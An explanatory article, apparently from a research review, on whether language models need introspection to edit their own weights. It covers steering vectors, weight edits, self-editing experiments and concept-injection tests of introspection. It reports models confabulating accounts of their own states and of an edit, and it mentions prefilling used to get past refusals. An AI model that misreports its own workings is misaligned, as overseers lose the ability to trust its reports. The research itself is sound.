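# Does a language model need introspection to edit itself? Access to internal representations and targeted self-editing

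## How a language model holds concepts, and how they can be edited

Self-editing in a language model is a change to its own internal workings that the model makes or directs. It may change the numbers the model computes while it reads a particular text, or the stored numbers that shape its behaviour on every text. Introspection is a model's ability to report on its own internal states without outside instruments. Engineers edit networks without any introspection, although a person who wants to drop a habit usually has to notice it first. The engineers read the numbers as data through code, which is called tool-based inspection, and in 2026 researchers gave language models the same tools. How much introspection self-editing needs depends on what there is to notice inside a model and what there is to change.

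### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model used repeatedly in the 2026 editing experiments, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, 24 layers, and a vector, or list, of 1,024 numbers for each token position (*Same Fix, Different Weights*, 2026).

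Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, as in the equations that Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give for a standard model:

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

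LN is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Each layer adds its output to the vector h, which is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to h, an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless a layer in between adds the opposite. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a given text, and they last only for that run. Weights are the stored numbers that determine how the network computes activations. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B has 873 million weights.

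A model working on a story about the sea has sea-related activations, but these are a passing state and are gone when it starts on a tax return. A tendency to flatter is a disposition, which is stored in the weights and shows up in the activations only when a text brings it out. So even a model with perfect access to its current activations could miss a disposition that the current text does not trigger. A model can also have flattery-related activations because a user asked for a toast, without having any lasting tendency to flatter.

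### Concepts as directions

Researchers look for concepts in directions, because a single one of the 1,024 numbers rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. A direction, also called a feature, is a vector in activation space whose presence corresponds to a concept or trait. To measure how much of a concept an activation contains, researchers multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products.

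The idea that networks represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of its appeal to older word vectors, in which "queen" lay close to "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. Several concepts can be present at once. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", which a model could represent as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball".

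Researchers generally think that a model holds far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, so most concepts can be only nearly perpendicular to one another. A later layer can still read overlapping concepts exactly in some cases. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. The layer reads "cat" by measuring along a line perpendicular to "happy", and reads "happy" by measuring along a line perpendicular to "cat".

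The hypothesis has a strong form, that all concepts are directions, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false, because models arrange the days of the week in a circle and some arrange numbers in a spiral. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case is not one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear measurement. The measurement was right 62–75% of the time when it classified stones as black or white, and 99% of the time when it classified them as "mine" or "yours". The network did represent the stones along directions, but these matched "mine" and "yours" rather than the colors a person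 would have tried first. Even an accurate measurement shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output.

A single everyday word can also cover several directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues split sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user, into agreement with false claims and exaggerated praise, and used agreement with true claims as a comparison. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, and steering along any one of the three had little effect on the other two behaviors. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*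 (2026), by contrast, a direction meant for sycophancy captured agreement in general, so suppressing it also made the model agree less with true statements. The two results are compatible because a direction of this kind captures everything that differs between two sets of examples, so the outcome depends on the examples and the layer. *MAxBench* (2026) argues more broadly that most steering work assumes one direction per concept, when many concepts take up several dimensions.

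Finding every direction by hand is impractical, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary. Another language model then reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it. These labels are often wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three experts each sort about a hundred features from the model Gemma-2-9b by hand, then used a classifier to extend each expert's judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. Only 45–51% of features fell into the category "Well-Explained", depending on the expert, though these percentages are rough because the classifier was not very accurate. Most of the other features had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. Some faults could not be seen from a single label. For example, one feature responded to words beginning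 with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature.

A correct label may still apply to more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in two models, spread over 18 layers. An editor therefore needs more than a concept's name to know which direction to change, and in which layer.

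### Making and applying a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations to push a model towards a concept. The usual recipe is a subtraction: the mean activation on prompts with the concept, minus the mean activation on neutral prompts. What the two sets share, such as grammar and format, largely cancels. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, subtracted the average over 50 unrelated words from the activation for a concrete noun. For abstract concepts such as betrayal they compared 20 sentences that expressed the concept with 20 that expressed a contrasting one. They then rescaled the difference to length 1 and added it at a chosen layer:

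h becomes h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the strength. When the experimenters then ask the model about its internal state, the procedure is called concept injection.

A model with three numbers per position can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose two prompts about the sea give the activations (2, 5, 1) and (4, 3, 1), with mean (3, 4, 1), and two neutral prompts give (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), with mean (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the neutral mean from the sea mean gives (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by this length gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

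Steering a new activation, h = (1, 2, 2), with α = 5 gives (1 + 3, 2 + 4, 2 + 0) = (4, 6, 2). The amount of "sea" rises by exactly 5, from 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. The third number does not change. But if a later layer reads another concept along (1, 0, 0), that reading also rises, from 1 to 4, even though the edit was not meant to change it. We would expect such side effects wherever directions overlap.

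A negative α pushes away from the concept. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which apply the same subtraction to character traits, and notes that negative steering can suppress a trait that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) has introduced into the weights. The trait remains in the weights, however, and returns when the steering stops. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts this reversibility among the method's merits, but it would be a defect in a self-edit meant to last.

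### Weakening a direction in the weights

To make the change permanent, one can edit the matrices that write into the residual stream. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describe two per layer, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the MLP. Such a matrix W takes the block's internal activity x and produces the vector Wx, which the layer adds to the stream. To weaken what W writes along a direction u of length 1, replace it:

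W becomes W − αuuᵀW

The row vector uᵀW gives how much each input contributes to the output along u. Multiplying it on the left by u gives the matrix uuᵀW, the part of W whose output lies along u. The formula subtracts a fraction α of that part. Since u has length 1, this multiplies W's output along u by 1 − α and leaves its output perpendicular to u unchanged.

We can reuse the sea direction without its third number, which is zero, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Let W have the rows (3, 2) and (4, 1).

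- uᵀW = (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (5, 2).
- uuᵀW has the rows (3, 1.2) and (4, 1.6).
- With α = 0.5, the new matrix has the rows (1.5, 1.4) and (2, 0.2).

For the input x = (1, 1), the old matrix outputs (5, 5), which contains 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units of "sea". The new matrix outputs (2.9, 2.2), which contains 3.5 units. Both outputs have a component of −1 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

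The sea component disappears when α = 1 and changes sign when α is greater than 1. Syed worked out that an edit made by the frontier model GPT-6 Astra had α = 6, which multiplies the component by −5. In the example, 7 units of "sea" would become −35. It is inaccurate to call an edit of that size "removal", because it reverses and amplifies the signal.

The formula changes only one matrix. A model with 24 layers has 48 of these output matrices, and the other 47 still write along u, so the editor has to choose which ones to change. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. It starts from a steering vector, measures how strongly the average output of each attention head and each MLP neuron aligns with it, and strengthens or weakens those components accordingly, leaving weakly aligned ones unchanged. The update has the same form as the formula above, with a separate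 α for each component. At equal performance on other tasks, it beat the best steering method tested by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness, which suggests that uniform steering disturbs much that is unrelated to the target.

Weights can also store a steering vector. Syed found internal channels in Qwen3.5-0.8B whose value hardly varies from token to token; one averages 2.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Changing the column of weights that multiplies such a channel makes the layer add nearly the same extra vector at every position. Syed tested this on an edit trained by gradient descent to stop the model's endless reasoning loops. On 96 mathematics problems, the original model scored 11.5% and the edited model 42.7%. The original model with three fixed vectors added to its activations scored 45.8%, though it finished somewhat fewer answers. For this kind of edit, steering and rewriting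 the weights have nearly the same effect, but the rewritten model doesn't need the vectors added each time it runs.

### Three routes to self-editing

A model could alter its activations during a run. To do this in code, by adding αv, it has to specify the direction v and a location, meaning a layer and token positions. An instruction to think about the sea is a looser way to change the activations, and whoever gives it doesn't have to specify a location or even know that layers exist. Neither method changes the weights.

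Changes to a model's weights persist. In weight-space programming, a language model reads and changes a network's weights by reasoning, without gradient descent. In self-rewriting, that network is the editor itself or a copy of it. The editor must always name a location, because an edit has to go into a particular matrix, but it does not need to know what is there. In *Self-WSP* (2026), the editor is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which chooses from a catalogue that lists 318 blocks of its own weights by name and shape. The surrounding program keeps an edit only if the changed model then solves enough additional questions, so the editor can guess and rely on this test to filter out bad guesses. Fan and colleagues let the editor read weights and activations before it decides, which allows an informed choice.

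The remaining route is for the model to write its own training data. The best-known example is SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a passage and writes out its implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on those sentences changes the model's weights, and the researchers then ask it questions about the passage without showing it again. A slower outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing data that led to better answers.

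The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on the passage together with implications the model had written itself raised the score to 39.7%. Two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a separate test, a model with one billion parameters chose how to transform example puzzles and how fast to train on them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. This test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

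*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL's self-edits are limited to training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. For edits of this kind, the model doesn't need to know where a concept is stored, because gradient descent computes how to change each weight to make the new sentences more probable. To flatter less, a model could write a few hundred blunt answers and train on them, provided it knew that it flattered. It would have little control over what else the training changed. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, performance on the earlier passages gradually declined.

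## The argument that self-editing requires introspection

Changing a trait on purpose takes some knowledge of the trait, and introspection looks like the natural way for a model to get it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A targeted edit takes five steps: noticing that something is amiss, naming it, locating it in the network, writing the change, and checking the result.
2. Noticing, naming and locating a trait require information about the model's own workings.
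3. A model can get this information only by introspection.
4. Therefore, a model that cannot introspect cannot make a targeted edit to itself.

This is the strong claim. The weak claim replaces premise 3 with the claim that introspection makes noticing, naming and locating easier or more accurate, but that the model has other ways to do them. Neither claim covers writing the change or checking it. Once an editor has a direction and a matrix, it can write the change in a line of code and check it by running the model on test questions.

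### Doubts about the premises

The argument applies only to targeted edits, and a model can improve itself without making one. In *Self-WSP*, one edit raised the small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 11.8% to 61.0%. According to the model's explanation, someone had multiplied certain weights by about −1.98 by mistake and the edit reversed this, but the edit actually multiplied them by −1.98 again. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) calls a self-modification "reflexive" if the system's representation of what it is changing helps cause the change, and "blind" if the system has no such representation. Cases where the system has a representation that doesn't affect the change fall in between, and the mistaken explanation seems to be one of these.

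Locating isn't always necessary either. SEAL, for example, leaves it to gradient descent.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defends the premise that self-editing requires introspection. For finite, self-contained systems, which do not receive their own code from their surroundings, it proves that "complete directed self-modification" is equivalent to having an introspective architecture. Part of the reasoning is that a system capable of such modification can also print its complete source code, and a procedure for doing so is in effect a complete self-description. Outside rewards don't remove the need for introspection, because they can help a system choose between changes but cannot give it the access it needs to make them.

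The theorem does not cover the 2026 editing experiments. If an operator gives a model its own weights, the system is no longer self-contained and needs no introspective architecture. According to the paper, such a model is not autonomous because it depends on external scaffolding. That is true, but a model with access to its weights as files can still edit itself without introspection. The theorem also concerns complete self-modification, which is a much larger task than dropping one habit.

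### Definitions of introspection

*Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity* (2017) uses "introspection" in an older computing sense, to mean a program's ability to process its own code as data and modify it. Every model that reads and edits its own weights introspects in this sense, which would make the strong claim trivially true. Researchers who test language models usually mean something narrower.

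Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

- **Accuracy:** the description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it doesn't have fails this criterion.
- **Grounding:** the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because its developers trained it to say so.
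- **Internality:** the causal path from the state to the description must not run through the model's own earlier outputs. A model may work out that a user has jailbroken it, meaning tricked it past its safety training, by seeing that its previous replies were strange.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must register the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" simply because of the push.

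The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Injecting the concept "love" does not by itself make the model say "yes", so a correct answer suggests an extra step of registering the thought. Lindsey calls this evidence indirect. Even the best models detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a similar requirement and give an example of a system that fails it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain length. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the state directly, not through any output, but the rule would not represent the state as a state. This failure matters a great deal for whether models have a faculty of self-monitoring, but less for editing, because the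 editor could still learn from the report that something was wrong.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a more permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, requiring only that a self-report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the internal state or mechanism it describes. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan reject this report as mimicry of how human writers talk. Such a report is a confabulation, a plausible self-report that is not based on the state it supposedly describes.

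They accept a second example, which involves sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged its temperature to be low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents", and judged its temperature to be high. The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement, so the temperature and the judgement were causally linked. But the link ran through the model's output, so the example fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

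Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reject the temperature example too. They compare it to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. They count a process as introspection if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

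They also tested the temperature reports on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used to generate its own sentences and those of other models. The models were no more accurate than chance, even on their own sentences.

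Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning knowledge of a model's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence could not match. How demanding this requirement is depends on the observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can access it internally and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. The paper compares this to hunger, which you can feel directly but others have to infer from your face or behavior. The requirement is much harder to meet if the observer can also read the model's activations, as an editor with tools could.

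Suppose a model tends to flatter users and must remove this habit from its weights. It reads the last fifty essay reviews it wrote, finds that it praised weak essays as warmly as strong ones, and correctly reports that it flatters. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, this is introspection, because the habit caused the reviews and the reviews caused the report. It is not introspection under Lindsey's definition, because the model got its evidence from its outputs, or under Song and colleagues' definition, because another model could have read the same reviews.

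Now suppose the model reports a pull towards praise before it has written anything, and the report disappears when experimenters remove the praise direction from the model's activations. This is much better evidence of introspection by Lindsey's criteria, though the experimenters would still need evidence of a metacognitive representation. To satisfy Song and colleagues, they would also have to show that no outsider could have detected the pull as reliably with the same amount of computation. An outsider who already had the praise direction could measure the pull in Qwen3.5-0.8B with 1,024 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of what the model itself uses. Finding the direction would take far more computation. Whether the model met Song and colleagues' standard would therefore depend on whether having the direction counts as special knowledge.

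Song and colleagues' definition fits the weak claim well because it compares reliability for the same amount of computation. A model could meet it even if an outsider could get the same information by using more computation. The strong claim requires that no outsider could get the information with any amount of computation, which is hard to believe when all of the network's weights and activations are available as data.

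### Three sources of self-knowledge

A model can learn about itself by introspecting, by drawing inferences from its own outputs, or by inspecting itself with tools. The table shows how each method could help remove the flattery habit. The introspection column assumes that the model's introspection works.

| Step | Introspection | Inference from outputs | Tool-based inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
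| Noticing | Reports a pull towards praise, but only while a text triggers it | Finds that weak essays got warm reviews | Finds unusually strong praise-related activations, if it knows to look for them |
| Naming | Says whether the pull is towards praise or towards agreement | Sorts the flattering replies into types | Compares activations for each type and reads feature labels, which are often wrong |
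| Locating | Would have to report a layer and a direction | Cannot do this, because the text does not show where the habit is stored | Computes a direction at each layer and tests the effect of changing it |
| Writing | Does not supply the numbers for an edit | Helps to choose examples of blunt replies to train on | Calculates new values for the chosen weights |
| Checking | Reports whether the pull has weakened on the current text | Rereads new replies to see if the praise is deserved | Runs the edited and unedited models on the same prompts with the same random seeds |

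A model could therefore complete all five steps without introspection, by noticing and naming the habit from its outputs and doing the rest with tools. Fan and colleagues' self-rewriting model worked roughly this way. The surrounding program gave it feedback on how its answers failed, and the model used code to look for the cause. So the strong claim fails for any model with these tools, unless "introspection" is defined broadly enough to include reading weights through code.

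The weak claim is harder to dismiss, because both alternatives to introspection have gaps. A model that flatters users might judge its own reviews too kindly and miss the habit, although an outside reader could notice it. Tools can measure almost anything inside a network, but the editor has to decide what to measure. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, an accurate report that the habit lay in a particular third of the layers would cut the candidate output matrices from 48 to 16. We expect introspection to help most when outputs give few clues, for example if the model flattered only in rare situations that nobody had tested.

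Human experience fits the weak claim better than the strong one. People often misreport the causes of their own choices, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), yet they still manage to change their habits. Similarly, a patient's pain may prompt a scan, but surgeons use the scan to find the tumour, so the patient doesn't need to feel where it is.

### The swap test

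A swap test is one way to measure what self-access adds. Another model of equal ability inspects and edits the same network with the same tools and budget. If it does as well as the model editing itself, self-access added nothing.

Researchers have mostly used this test on explanations and predictions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes results on both sides. In the most detailed test of internal features, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a direction from Llama-3.1-8B as if it were a word in its prompt, and had to say what kind of text activates that direction. The researchers then tested the explainers on features left out of training and on full activation vectors. The feature score, out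 of 100, is another model's rating of how closely the description matched a reference label. The activation score, also out of 100, measures how well the description predicted where the vector would be active.

| Explainer | Unseen features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
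| Qwen3-8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B did better than the unrelated model and, on full activations, much better than a relative with almost nine times as many parameters. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, which has no access to Llama-3.1-8B's states, did just as well. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations, which let one model interpret a direction taken from the other. This helps an editor, but any close relative of the model would have the same advantage. The experimenters also gave the explainers each direction, so the explainers did not have to notice or locate anything.

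Lindsey describes a similar finding about behavior from an earlier paper by Song, Hu and Mahowald. Models predicted the outputs of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but had no further advantage in predicting their own.

Other swap tests gave conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A third model then used the explanation to predict the first model's behavior. The first model's own explanations improved these predictions more than the replacements did, even when the replacements came from a stronger model. Because no replacement came from the same family, this advantage could reflect either the model's access to itself or the similarity between models in a family. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction.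 It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and also trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

These studies test noticing and naming at most, and a model could explain itself well but still edit itself badly. *Self-WSP* includes a variant of the swap test for editing, which replaces the editor with a program that makes random edits. With the same budget and rules for keeping edits, the best random result on GSM8K was 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for self-editing. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, random search found no improvement, while self-editing raised accuracy from about 7% to 17.3%. With about 70% more attempts, random search reached 13.6%. The model therefore contributed something on MATH500, but this could have been general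 knowledge about neural networks, which an unrelated model would also have.

*Self-WSP* also tested an editor that kept its original weights while the network it was editing changed. On average, it did about as well as an editor that changed along with the network. This is only a partial swap, because the frozen editor was still an earlier version of the same model. A full test on the flattery habit would need at least three editors of equal ability: the flattering model, a close relative and an unrelated model. If the flattering model and its relative beat the unrelated model by the same margin, the advantage would come from similarity. There would be evidence that the flattering model's access to itself had helped only if it also beat its relative.

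## Concept injection: the method and the first results

Researchers need evidence that models have access to their own internal representations before they can ask how much that access helps with self-editing. Asking a model in conversation can't provide this evidence, because a confabulation can be as convincing as a report grounded in the model's internal state. If a model answers that it is thinking about the sea, researchers have no known correct answer to compare it with.

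Concept injection tests a model's reports about its internal state by adding a known concept to that state. An experimenter adds the steering vector for "bread", for example, to the model's activations, while the text of the conversation gives no hint of it. If the model names bread when the vector is present and not otherwise, its report depends on its internal state. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested nine of the company's Claude models this way, from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1, in a study first published in October 2025.

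### The protocol

To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average of recordings made the same way for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "laughter". Because the model is about to discuss bread at that token, the vector may also include some readiness to talk about it. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words this way, including "dust", "secrecy" and "amphitheaters".

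In the test, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the end of the answer. Control trials use the same text without an injection, so the model can't infer from the wording whether a thought was injected.

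Nobody knew in advance which layer and strength would work, so Lindsey tried layers spread evenly through each network and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination. Each vector was injected at the layer it came from. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, and at high strengths the concept dominated the answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent, claim that the model had noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept or a close relative. The claim had to come before the concept word or together with it. These answers from Opus 4.1 show how the rules work:

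| Injected concept | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constellations | Reports a sudden awareness of constellations that nothing in the conversation explains | Pass |
| Ocean | "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." | Fail: the concept affects the answer, but the model denies the injection |
| Amphitheaters | Denies an injection, mentions its "typical amphitheaters", then takes the denial back | Fail: the word came before the claim |
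| Vegetables, at high strength | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | Fail: does not answer the question |

One of the grader's rules is lenient because it allows "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer, and a model that was merely biased towards the word could write that sentence without recognizing that anything was unusual.

### Detection and naming in about a fifth of trials

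In one example, Lindsey subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters and injected the difference into Opus 4.1. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so immediately, before the injection had changed its output in any way that could have revealed the concept.

The report satisfies Lindsey's internality criterion because Opus 4.1 made it before the injection had visibly affected its text. If the model had first written half a sentence in capitals, it could have inferred the injection from its own text. It probably did something like this in the "amphitheaters" case, where it reported an injection only after writing the odd word.

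Lindsey picked the "all caps" example by hand. In the systematic test with 50 words, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models (the versions Anthropic released) gave no false positives in 100 control trials. The other models scored lower, and the more capable of them did not reliably do better.

Lucky guesses can't explain a rate of 20%. A model that always answered "yes" and guessed from the list of 50 words would be right 2% of the time, and the models never saw the list. The exact rate is less certain, because 20% in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%.

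A more serious worry is that the injection might make the model say "yes" to anything and then steer it to name the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer "yes" more often. The vector might also have pushed the model to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, which also suggests that the original figure was not greatly inflated.

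Opus 4.1 did best with vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success with every category tested, including countries, famous people and verbs. With random vectors, the model reported something only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors led to reports about as often as ordinary ones, but the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these answers up, though it may still have detected that something was there.

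The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers showed signs of the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up on open models, also found fewer detections and more false positives when the prompt did not mention injection. This unprompted test is more relevant to self-editing, because nobody can tell a model with an unknown fault that there may be something to find.

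Even under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 failed about four times out of five. The successful reports also contain many details that the experiment cannot check. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* quotes an answer in which Claude describes "something that feels like an intrusive thought". The experiment can confirm that the answer depended on the injection and that the model named the right concept, but not that anything felt intrusive. Lindsey thinks the wording of the question may well have prompted the model to confabulate such details.

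Models also never encounter injection in training or ordinary use. The study's author told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode" for this reason. Models might do better with states that arise naturally, or they might do worse, because a natural state usually fits the text and so stands out less.

### Telling an injected concept from the text

Because the vectors come from activations on text, an injection might work by making the model "hallucinate" the concept as part of its input. Lindsey's second experiment tested whether models could distinguish the injected concept from the text they were reading. The model read a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, over its tokens. In one run, the model had to say what word it thought about when it read the sentence. In another, with the same injection,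 it had to repeat the sentence.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, and injection strengths of up to 16. For the first question, a grader chose which of ten words, one of them the injected concept, was closest to the model's answer, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, the model had to reproduce the sentence word for word. Every model answered both questions correctly far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

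This makes the "hallucination" explanation less likely, because the model could still copy the sentence accurately while the concept was present. But the result is weaker evidence of introspection than the first experiment, because a pull towards the word "bread" would be enough to answer the first question. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising, since earlier work had shown that the middle and late layers hold more abstract information than the words themselves. The result was also fragile, since removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse.

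### Disowning a word the model did not choose

The third experiment asked models about their own answers rather than about injected thoughts. Developers can write part of a model's answer for it, which is called prefilling, and some users do this to get around refusals. Lindsey again asked for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but prefilled a random answer such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

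A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely response. It could also check what it had computed just before answering and find no plan to say "bread". To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector over the sentence that came before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, so a model that relied only on the text should still have said it didn't intend the word. Instead, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, the reason made little sense, and the model then backed away from it.

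Lindsey measured how often models called a prefilled word an accident, using 50 pairs of sentences and words. In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept before the prefilled word lowered this rate significantly at some layers. Injecting it afterwards, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. A control that injected the vector for a random other word ruled out the possibility that any disturbance would lower the rate. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other models showed smaller ones.

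Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model using introspection for a practical purpose without being asked to introspect. However, it does not fully distinguish a stored intention from a changed reading of the sentence. The "bread" vector may have made a sentence about a clock seem more closely related to bread, which would have made the prefilled word look like a reasonable answer.

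### Different layers, different mechanisms

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting an injected thought, and at telling it apart from text, when Lindsey injected it about two-thirds of the way through the network. The prefill effect peaked earlier, slightly past the halfway point, and injections at the two-thirds layer had little effect on it. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than a single general faculty of introspection. The peaks don't show exactly where those mechanisms are. Lindsey injected each vector at the layer it came from, so a peak may reflect where the model represents concepts clearly as well as where it processes them. The model did not report a layer in any of these experiments.

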